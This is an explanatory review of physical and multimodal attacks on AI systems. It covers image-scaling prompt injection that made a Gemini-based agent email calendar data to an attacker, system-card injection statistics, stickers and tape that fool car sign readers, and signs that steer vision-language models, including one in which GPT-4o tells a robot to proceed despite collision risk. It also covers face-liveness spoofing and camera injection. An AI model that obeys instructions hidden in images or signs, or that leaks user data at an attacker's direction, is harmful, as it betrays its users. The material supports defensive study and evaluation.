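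*Bicubic interpolation*, another common method, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but weights them unequally. In one widely used version, shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height gives the four central pixels of each block a weight of about 0.35 each, while the other 12 have weights close to zero or slightly negative. Raising the four central pixels by 100 makes the block only 25 brighter on average, but it makes the new pixel about 141 brighter. Trail of Bits used this imbalance in software that adjusted the pixels in large dark areas of a picture so that, after shrinking, the background turned red and the letters stayed black.

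Different programs carry out the same method in slightly different ways, so an attacker first has to work out what a service uses. Trail of Bits sent test images with checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and identified the method from the distortions. It then demonstrated the attack on these products:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workshop for developers, running a Gemini model
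- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the researchers connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links apps. Zapier's default configuration let the model use every Zapier function without asking the user. When the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, text hidden in it made the model send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

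The user had no preview of the shrunken image. According to SecurityWeek, this makes the attack even harder to discover. Vertex AI Studio was misleading because it displayed the original image instead of the version the model received.

Trail of Bits showed that the attack is possible on all six products but gave no success rates, so its reliability is unclear from these tests. The Gemini CLI demonstration also depended on the permission settings. If the tool had asked before sending the email, an alert user could have stopped it. Trail of Bits includes no reply from Google or Genspark and doesn't report whether either company changed its product, so readers can't tell from the post how many of the six are still vulnerable.

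The most direct fix the company proposes is to stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads. This would inconvenience people with large photographs, but if they shrank the pictures themselves, they could see any hidden text that appeared. A service that must shrink images should show the user what the model will receive, even in command-line tools. This preview helps only if someone checks it, so it does little to protect an agent that collects images on its own. Switching to a less vulnerable scaling method is a weak defence because attackers can adapt.

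Trail of Bits considers secure design the strongest protection, including a rule that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. Unlike the other fixes, this applies however the instruction got in. The same researchers have since looked beyond image scaling. According to the summary of their 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, audio conversion and other processing steps can also become routes for prompt injection.

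### Image tests in system cards

A short vision section in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. OpenAI introduced the test with ChatGPT Agent. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse in the hate category, but the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's description of the vision test doesn't mention images tuned to the encoder or designed to change when shrunk, so the test is closest to Microsoft's case, in which a person puts part of a request into a picture. The description also doesn't give the number of requests. The card's description of its jailbreak tests, which showed the large gains over Sol, doesn't mention images.

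Earlier models had already scored highly on what appears to be the same test. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores between 93.5% and 100% for four older OpenAI models in six categories of harm. Detecting a small decline from scores this high takes many requests. If a model responds safely to 98 of 100 requests, the 95% margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so a real decline of two points could easily look like chance. With 1,000 requests, the margin would be about one point.

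Less information is available on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic advertises improved vision, which could also help the model read text that an attacker has made faint or distorted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the system card and lists a section on prompt injection in agents but none on images. The post focuses on what is new, so the list doesn't prove that Anthropic left out an image test.

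Both companies publish much more about prompt injection in general. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, about two thirds less often than against Sol (27.0%). In OpenAI's internal test, resistance to individual attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold reduction in failures. However, OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red in this test. Gray Swan's attacks came from elsewhere, so they are probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

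The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.8% after 15 attempts for the original Fable 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5. The two models have the same weights, so the small difference is probably noise. OpenAI and Anthropic used different collections of attacks, so neither rate shows that Claude is safer than Astra.

Gray Swan's tests for OpenAI covered coding, using software tools and operating a computer. The overall rate counts an instruction in a screenshot the same way as one in a text file, so a model could do well on average and still be vulnerable to attacks through images.

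VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that Anthropic had reported prompt injection tests for four kinds of use with Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI had reported a single score for one kind of use with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card for Astra is a clear improvement. Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x, even though five of the six products that Trail of Bits attacked were Google's.

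### Agents that read the screen

An agent that operates a computer typically takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and then takes another screenshot. Everything on the screen, including advertisements, pop-ups and emails from strangers, can enter the model as image tokens. An attacker can therefore get text into the model's image input by putting it on a page the agent visits, without uploading a picture.

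The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that attack success can depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

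These last two percentages match 11 and eight successes out of 14. The computer-use results for Sonnet 4.5 also fit a test with 14 scenarios, so the safeguards probably changed the outcome in only three. The gap between coding and the graphical interface is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. But images may not be the only cause, because the two settings also differ in their tasks and in the actions available to the agent.

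Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Results for Sonnet 4.5 were similar, at 13.8% without safeguards, 10.8% with the original ones and 1.9% with the improved ones. Most of the protection in the final product came from the newer safeguards, so a company that builds its own browser agent on the same model can't assume it will get the same result.

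By July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reports. OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would obey a page they had no reason to trust. It gave an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent could reach a simulated message board, where OpenAI had posted instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of trials and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't predict how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary use.

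A screen can mislead an agent even without an attacker. In another of OpenAI's tests, the models worked in realistic email, sales and project management software, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items. Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. OpenAI then gave the models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, similar to the confirmation rule that Trail of Bits recommends. Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, but its rate of data leaks fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra's rate of data leaks barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

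A written policy works only if the model identifies which actions need approval, and it may fail to do so if it has misread the screen. Software outside the model can enforce the rule more reliably by holding every email or payment until the user approves it.

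## Altered road signs and driver-assistance cameras

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and neural networks that search its pictures for lane markings, signs and other vehicles. Some cars only display the results to the driver, while others use them to steer or set their speed. Cars that steer or set their speed may have to act within seconds, which can leave no time for the driver to approve an action first, as a user can with an agent's email. An attacker can carry out a physical evasion attack on either kind of car by changing something on or beside the road, without altering the car's software.

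### Tencent's stickers and McAfee's tape

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, had already hacked the Autopilot computer, so it could feed in its own images and read the network's output. This access helped the researchers develop their attacks, but the finished attacks on lane recognition didn't require a hacked car.

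They first tried to make a lane marking disappear. Patches around a real line did remove it from the car's display, but the patches were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers concluded that lane recognition was robust, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. They then wondered whether a network this good at recognizing damaged lanes might also see lanes that weren't there. A few small stickers on the ground at an intersection were enough. With Autosteer on, the car took them for a continuation of the line on its right and headed into the lane for oncoming traffic. (A later study by Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, with co-authors from the same lab, has a title that sums up the problem.)

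Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. In its replies, which Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla mentioned security updates for the flaw that had let the lab take over the steering, but no change to lane recognition. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the research: "Solid work by Keen, as usual" (The Register, 2019).

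The security company McAfee tested a different camera, Mobileye's EyeQ3, in a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. According to *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the researchers first designed stickers that fooled their own sign classifier, which used a webcam. The stickers worked on the cars almost immediately, so the team began removing them to see how few it needed. In the end, the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 when the team lengthened the middle bar of the 3 with one two-inch piece of black tape. The car then began to accelerate under cruise control, and the driver braked well before it reached 85. This seemed to work only when the driver switched on cruise control by double-tapping a lever.

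McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. Both thanked McAfee but announced no plans to fix the existing system. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports that Tesla ruled out a fix for that generation of cars. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such signs, and a 2020 vehicle with the latest version resisted the attack in very limited tests. In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), Mobileye adds that the altered sign could also fool people, and that it designed the camera to assist a human driver, not to support autonomous driving.

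Mobileye was partly right about the sign, since the tape does make the 3 look more like an 8. But most drivers would doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary 35 mph road. The test exposed a weakness in the whole system as well as in the camera, because the car would raise its speed by 50 mph based on one sign.

Testers and manufacturers sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* describes an attack on another Mobileye product, in which a drone projected a false road sign. According to *Signs from above*, an article about the test, Mobileye insisted that there was no exploit or flaw, because the system had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it. The article's author objected that no human driver would have accepted the projection as a real sign.

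### Optimizing over many views

In a digital attack, the attacker sets the value of every pixel. On the road, the camera sees the object from changing distances and angles and in changing light. A printer may get the colours slightly wrong, and fine details may be too small for the camera to resolve.

Tesla used a camera and a neural network to detect rain and control the windscreen wipers. Keen's researchers altered a digital image to raise the network's rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although the picture looked almost the same to a person. They couldn't alter every pixel of a real scene, so they put a television in front of the car. Fine speckles on the screen had little effect, probably because the camera couldn't resolve them, but a coarser pattern resembling the texture of water or stone started the wipers on a dry windscreen.

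Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general method for physical attacks, called *expectation over transformation*. The attacker simulates many views of the object and looks for one change that works well on average. Let x be the object's original colouring, d the change, y the wrong label that the attacker wants, and t a simulated view, with its own distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. The attacker looks for the d that maximizes

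E[ log P(y | t(x + d)) − λ × D(t(x + d), t(x)) ],

where E is the average over all the views. D measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalizes that difference. At each step, the program draws a batch of random views, calculates the gradient for each, and adjusts the colouring in the direction that helps most on average.

Suppose there are four views and two possible changes to the sign. The first change gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from straight ahead but only 1% from the other three angles. The second gives it 60% from all four. An attacker who optimizes for the front view alone would choose the first. Under the new objective, the attacker would choose the second, because its average log probability over the four views is −0.51, compared with −3.46 for the first.

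Athalye and colleagues used the method to 3D-print a turtle that an image classifier mistook for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and identified correctly in two. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59 photographs. An attack that has to survive a wider range of views generally needs a larger change, which makes it more visible. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes a similar use of random variations to make printed signs that fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions.

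### Three published attacks on four cars

Most earlier researchers tested altered road signs on academic AI models, and the few tests on commercial cars each involved one vehicle model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They presented the results at NDSS, a leading security conference, in February 2025.

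Wang and colleagues chose three published *hiding attacks*, which use stickers to stop a camera from detecting a real sign. These were the only ones that had already worked in the physical world against models whose inner workings the attackers didn't know. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They developed each attack on two freely available models, then tried it on the cars without access to the cars' software.

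Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs; one car could read both. Testing these five pairings of car and sign with the three attacks and two development models gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
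|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car, the only one that could read both kinds of sign, and each worked on all three drives. The attack with the best laboratory results never worked, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car. The laboratory results were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work, as well as to how often.

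Three drives are too few to establish the success rate of any one combination. Even an attack that works 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. The overall pattern is much more convincing, because the attacks failed in 84 of the 90 drives. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars sold in 2023 with sign recognition. This seems generous, because the figure includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

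### How a car's memory changes the result

One likely reason for the gap is that some cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept theirs until they had passed the sign's position.

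To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the camera might detect it. An *appearing attack*, which makes the camera see a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. Suppose the camera has m chances to detect and memorize a sign on the way towards it, and the attack succeeds with probability fⱼ at chance j. If the chances are independent, the success rates are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

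appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If every f is 50% and m is 5, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign and a 97% chance of making a false one appear. Testing only the model would give 50% for both.

When Wang and colleagues attacked a model with full knowledge of it, RP₂ hid a stop sign almost every time at 20 to 30 metres, but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%, but a car that misses the sign from far away can still detect it when it gets closer. If the camera had one chance to detect the sign in each five-metre stretch, the attack would succeed less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues averaged over several speeds and memory times and got a success rate of 6.6%. The same calculation reduced the success rate of FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%, and that of SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%.

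The formulas exaggerate the contrast somewhat. If an attack fools the network at 15 metres, it will probably also fool it at 14, so the chances aren't independent. Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on it.

The speed of the test matters too. The number of chances is roughly

m = L / (v × s),

where L is the distance over which the camera can read the sign, v is the car's speed, and s is the time it needs to memorize the sign. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph. With L at 30 metres and s at one second, the camera gets about 13 chances at that speed but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 25% of the slow drives and 81% of the fast ones. Hiding attacks might therefore do better on a real road than they did on the roof, at least against cars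 that remember signs.

Testing the model alone can also mislead researchers about which improvements matter. When Wang and colleagues measured an appearing attack image by image, one published refinement raised its average success rate by about 22 percentage points. When they took memory into account, the simpler version already succeeded 98.2% of the time, so the refinement added less than two points.

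Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks that make a car misread one sign as another, as McAfee's tape did. For speed limits, the effect of such an attack would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one.

### False signs and false distances

The formulas suggest that false signs are the bigger problem for cars with memory, and a later experiment supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to a camera. An attacker could put them on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. On cars from two leading brands, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Memory can't explain all of the difference between this and the 6.67% for hiding attacks,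 because Ma and colleagues used a newer method they designed to transfer between models.

They also addressed Mobileye's objection to the projected sign. If people see a stop sign too, the camera has arguably worked correctly, so the attack has to fool only the camera. In their user study, 68% of participants recognized pictures from an earlier method as traffic signs.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that attackers can also use black-and-white stripes to make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is. A system with two cameras calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures, and repeated stripes make it hard to match a stripe in one picture to the same stripe in the other. For example, if the distance in metres is 500 divided by the shift in pixels, an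 obstacle 20 metres away shifts by 25 pixels. If the stripes are ten pixels apart and the software matches the wrong one, it may measure a shift of 15 pixels and place the obstacle 33 metres away.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental vehicles and robots use a vision-language model to decide what to do. Such a model can interpret a sign that its designers didn't plan for, like a handwritten detour notice, but it may also follow a sign that an attacker has put up, which is a form of prompt injection through the camera.

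In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for signs that would work from many views. Their program tried different wordings, colours and positions, and gradually focused on the combinations that most often produced the attacker's chosen answer. They tested the signs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and on InternVL, a small open-weight model. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer. The first three rows use pictures that weren't used in the search, and the last two use photographs from a small robot car facing an obstacle.

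| Task | GPT-4o: no attack | GPT-4o: attack | InternVL: no attack | InternVL: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a safe roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Deciding what a car should do | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

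GPT-4o was the more vulnerable model even though it made fewer mistakes without an attack. Burbano and colleagues attribute its vulnerability to its better text recognition. In one case, GPT-4o's response noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then advised the robot to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

The wording mattered more than the appearance. In the drone landing task, poorly chosen words in optimized colours fooled GPT-4o 6.3% of the time. Well-chosen words in plain colours raised this to 25.5%, and optimizing both raised it to 72.8%. A failed test with one hand-lettered sign is therefore weak evidence that a model resists this kind of attack.

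A chatbot can treat all text in a picture as untrusted, but a car that ignored every written instruction would be dangerous. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a "turn right" sign, which may direct traffic around a roadblock, point to an irrelevant car park, or lead the vehicle off a cliff. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on helpful and misleading signs. The models read the signs well but often made little use of them. Those with better spatial perception were more likely to follow misleading signs than helpful ones.

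Six existing defences made the systems ignore too many useful signs. Chang and colleagues propose separating the part that describes the scene from the part that decides what to do, so that the system can judge whether a sign is relevant and trustworthy. In their tests, this preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. The household-robot part of the evaluation had only 100 test cases, so the result needs to be confirmed on a larger set, preferably against attackers who adapt to the defence.

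Text may disrupt a driving model even without hostile commands. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes attacks on one that reasons in words as it plans a route. The model often ignored clearly written malicious instructions. But when the researchers corrupted the text in realistic ways, harmless text disrupted the model about as often as malicious text did. A filter that looks only for dangerous commands would miss the harmless text.

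### What regulators require and carmakers disclose

Vehicle rules require security testing mostly in general terms. UN Regulation No. 155, which the European Union applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks and test their protections before a vehicle type gets approval. It sets no pass mark for altered signs, so manufacturers have considerable freedom to choose which attacks to try. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples in its requirements for high-risk systems, but it leaves most vehicle systems to vehicle legislation.

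In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and airbags. After McAfee's test, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, called for autonomous cars to pass a "vision test". Beene reports that safety advocates asked regulators and Congress for the same thing. Such a test would have to include both false and hidden signs and use the complete car at normal road speeds, or it would repeat the weaknesses of the laboratory studies.

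Manufacturers often point to other safeguards. Mobileye said in 2020 that autonomous vehicles would combine cameras with other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps. Such maps should help with permanent signs, but less with temporary ones at roadworks. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the system used anything except the camera. The systems may use other sources that the manuals don't mention, but buyers can't easily check.

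Neither Tesla nor Mobileye gave an attack success rate or described its own adversarial tests in its replies. An AI developer's system card usually gives at least some of this information. Wang and colleagues list five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, and tested four of them. They reported their results to the four manufacturers and agreed not to reveal which car was which. The owner of one of these cars can't tell from the study whether theirs is the model that missed the altered stop signs, or whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

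## Spoofing tests of face recognition

Many customers of face recognition companies ask for an outside spoofing test, whereas a carmaker can sell a sign-reading camera without publishing how it handles altered signs. The spoofing test follows an international standard. An accredited laboratory spends weeks holding photographs, screens and masks up to the camera, then reports how many fooled it.

### How a face check works

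In face verification, software checks that the person using a banking app, for example, is the person who opened the account. A neural network turns each picture of a face into an *embedding*, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to give similar lists to two pictures of the same person and different lists to pictures of different people. Let r be the picture on file, x the new one and E(x) the new picture's embedding. The system calculates the distance

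D(x, r) = ‖E(x) − E(r)‖

and declares a match if D is no greater than a threshold τ. Suppose τ is 1.0. The customer's new selfie might have a distance of 0.7, and a stranger's might have 1.4. A printed photograph of the customer might have 0.75, so it would match too. Better matching can't solve this problem, because the photograph really does show the right face.

Developers therefore add *liveness detection*, a second model that gives the picture a score L(x) for how likely it is to show a live person. The system lets the user in only if

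D(x, r) ≤ τ and L(x) ≥ λ,

where λ is the liveness threshold. *Passive* liveness detection works from the picture alone and may look for the edge of a sheet of paper or the texture of a screen. *Active* detection asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows the camera a fake in place of a live face. The attacker usually wants to pass as somebody else, but may only want to avoid recognition, for instance when entering a casino that has banned them. Some physical attacks instead target the face-matching network, much as an altered road sign targets a sign classifier. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes one such attack by MITRE's own AI red team. The team aimed to make a commercial face identification service return a particular wrong answer, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*,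 which reproduces the ATLAS record. Laboratories mostly test with copies of a real face, so passing their tests is weak evidence that a system can resist attacks like MITRE's.

### A test under ISO/IEC 30107-3

The standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets out principles and methods for measuring how well a product detects presentation attacks and for reporting the results (ISO, 2023). It has no pass mark, so laboratories set their own. iBeta, a NIST-accredited laboratory in Colorado, publishes its rules in *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*.

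Testers group fakes into *species*, each made in the same way, such as latex masks. They then measure two error rates:

- The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of fakes of one species that the system accepts as live.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of real people's attempts that the system rejects as fake.

These apply to liveness detection on its own. In a full-system test, the fake also has to match a particular enrolled person.

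iBeta's three levels differ in the attacker's money, time and skill. The table combines its published rules with its recent test letters and iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), an older guide for customers.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fakes | Photographs, paper masks, videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation | Custom-made, hyper-realistic masks |
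| Materials per species | Up to $30 | Up to $300 | Looser limit |
| Time per species | 8 hours | 24 hours | 56 hours |
| Tester's experience | None | At least one earlier test of this kind | At least ten earlier tests and 16 hours of research |
| Fakes accepted | 0% | Up to 1% | Up to 5% |
| Real users refused | Up to 15% | Up to 15% | Up to 10% |

In a liveness-only test, iBeta aims for 150 fakes and 50 attempts by real people for each type of fake. Volunteers pose for photographs or sit for a cast of their face, so the fakes are better than a criminal could usually make, and the test is harsher in that respect. Customers can't choose the attacks. If a product asks users to smile or blink, iBeta adapts the fakes to do so.

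Recent letters match these figures. iBeta's *CMC ATI PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports that none of 900 fakes fooled an app on an iPhone 11 in April. iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes a test of three types of fake on two phones, again with 900 fakes and no successes. iBeta introduced Level 3 in June 2025, and its public list had only three products at that level by mid-July 2026.

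A product can refuse nearly 15% of genuine attempts and still pass iBeta's Level 2 test. iBeta had no limit at first, then set one at 20% and later lowered it to 15%. The limit matters because a developer can reduce the number of accepted fakes just by raising λ, which also makes the product refuse more customers. Anthropic made a similar trade-off with the safety margin on Fable 5's classifiers. iBeta's public letters give the success rate of the fakes but leave the measured refusal rate to a separate report, so a buyer who reads only the letter can't tell whether the product refuses 1% of genuine attempts or 14%.

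A pass also covers only the version that iBeta tested. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) is for version 2.4.2 of Iris ID's software, while its *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025), from five months later, is for version 2.5.3. Neither letter shows how a single version handles both cheap photographs and expensive masks. The update probably didn't make the software worse at spotting photographs, but the two letters don't confirm this.

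### How much zero successes can rule out

As with repeated jailbreak attempts, n independent fakes that each have a chance p of success all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

(This approximation is known as the rule of three. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, uses it for the rate at which a system accepts the wrong person.)

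The table gives the limits for iBeta's tests when no fake succeeds. The full-system row follows iBeta's *Suprema PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026), which describes a test with six people, five species of fake, and ten attempts for each combination of person and species.

| Test | Fakes | Limit for all fakes together | Limit for one species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, liveness only | 900 | 0.33% | 2.0% |
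| Level 2, liveness only | 750 | 0.40% | 2.0% |
| Level 3, liveness only, one phone | 450 | 0.66% | 2.0% |
| Level 2, full system | 300 | 0.99% | 4.9% |

The last column is more useful for judging the risk because an attacker will choose whichever kind of fake works best, not a balanced mixture. The results of a Level 1 test would not be very surprising if one of the six species had a true success rate of 1 in 60.

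Even these limits are probably too low, because the attempts aren't independent. A laboratory might make ten latex masks and show each one 15 times. If each mask nearly always works or nearly always fails, the 150 attempts amount to little more than ten independent trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 2%.

Retries also weaken the evidence. Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article on a trade news site, says that a company may retry twice if it fails the preparatory review and once if it fails the test. A product that lets through one fake in 1,000 has a 41% chance of passing Level 1 at the first attempt. With one retry and no improvement, its chance rises to 65%. Retries are reasonable because a company that fails will usually fix something first, but the public letter looks the same either way. iBeta also posts letters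 only with the customer's consent, so its list shows successes but not how many products failed.

Levels aren't comparable between laboratories either. BixeLab, another testing company, gave Oz Forensics a Level 3 pass after 100 fakes of four species, according to Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab*. None succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3% overall and about 11% for each species if BixeLab divided the attempts evenly. Those fakes may have been better than iBeta's, so the smaller test wasn't necessarily easier. In 2022, the FIDO Alliance's certification allowed success rates of 15% at one level and 7% at the next, but every product had to face 14 species, including masks, so a buyer who compared only the pass marks would probably underrate it.

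### NIST's comparison of 82 algorithms

NIST instead gave every developer's software the same images. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine images. The images stayed on NIST's computers. All the attack types were public knowledge, so developers could have prepared for them, but NIST didn't tell them which ones it would use.

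The results varied widely, and only a small share of the algorithms detected attacks well. The table shows how many fakes the best algorithm for each type of attack missed when its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine still images. "Impersonation" and "avoiding recognition" were separate tasks.

| Type of attack | Missed, impersonation | Missed, avoiding recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
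| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

No single algorithm achieved all of these results, because the best one changed from row to row. Choosing the best of dozens after the test also makes the winner look more accurate than it is, especially for silicone masks, where NIST had only 207 pictures. A bank that bought one of the algorithms should expect more errors than the table shows.

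Most of the ordinary pictures showed the edge of the photograph or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST cropped these out to make the zoomed pictures, every algorithm made more errors, and some made many more. Those algorithms had apparently relied on the surroundings as well as the face. An attacker could exploit this by holding the picture closer to the camera.

Ngan and colleagues also improved detection by simply adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

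Many products score zero at iBeta even though NIST found many weaknesses, partly because NIST tested only passive software on stored pictures. A phone can flash coloured light at the user's face, measure depth or prompt the user to move, and many algorithms in the study did better with video than with a single still. Another reason is that NIST reported every algorithm's results, including the bad ones. NIST's figures are therefore better for comparing software, while iBeta's are closer to how a complete product performs. Developers submitted the algorithms to NIST in January and February 2023, so NIST's error rates are a poor guide to the products on sale in late 2026.

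### Replacing the camera

In all of these tests, somebody shows a fake to a camera. In an *injection attack*, the attacker replaces the picture after it leaves the camera and before the software calculates the embedding. A simple way is to use a *virtual camera*, a program that other software treats as a camera but that plays a video the attacker chose. The liveness detector then has no paper edge or screen to detect. ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes injection attacks because it covers only what happens at the capture device.

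ATLAS includes a real crime of this kind. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people in China got into a local government's tax system, set up a fake company and sent invoices to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, they used a virtual camera app to feed a generated video to the facial recognition service, which accepted them as the victim. They then used the victim's access to send the invoices.

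The $77 million shows how much a false identity can be worth, but it doesn't measure how often the face check failed, because most of the money came from what the attackers did after they gained access. The case also shows that a liveness certificate may not cover the kind of attack a system faces. The tax system's software could have rejected all 900 fakes in a Level 1 test and still accepted the video.

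ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), an early draft of a new standard, divides an injection attack into two parts. The *method* is how the attacker gets the false data into the system, and the *instrument* is the false data itself, such as a generated video of the victim. A developer can defend against either. If the virtual camera goes unnoticed 10% of the time and the generated face passes 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the attack succeeds

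0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

of the time. But attackers who find a method that one version of an app reliably overlooks can keep using it. The first number is then close to 1, and the success rate rises to about 20%.

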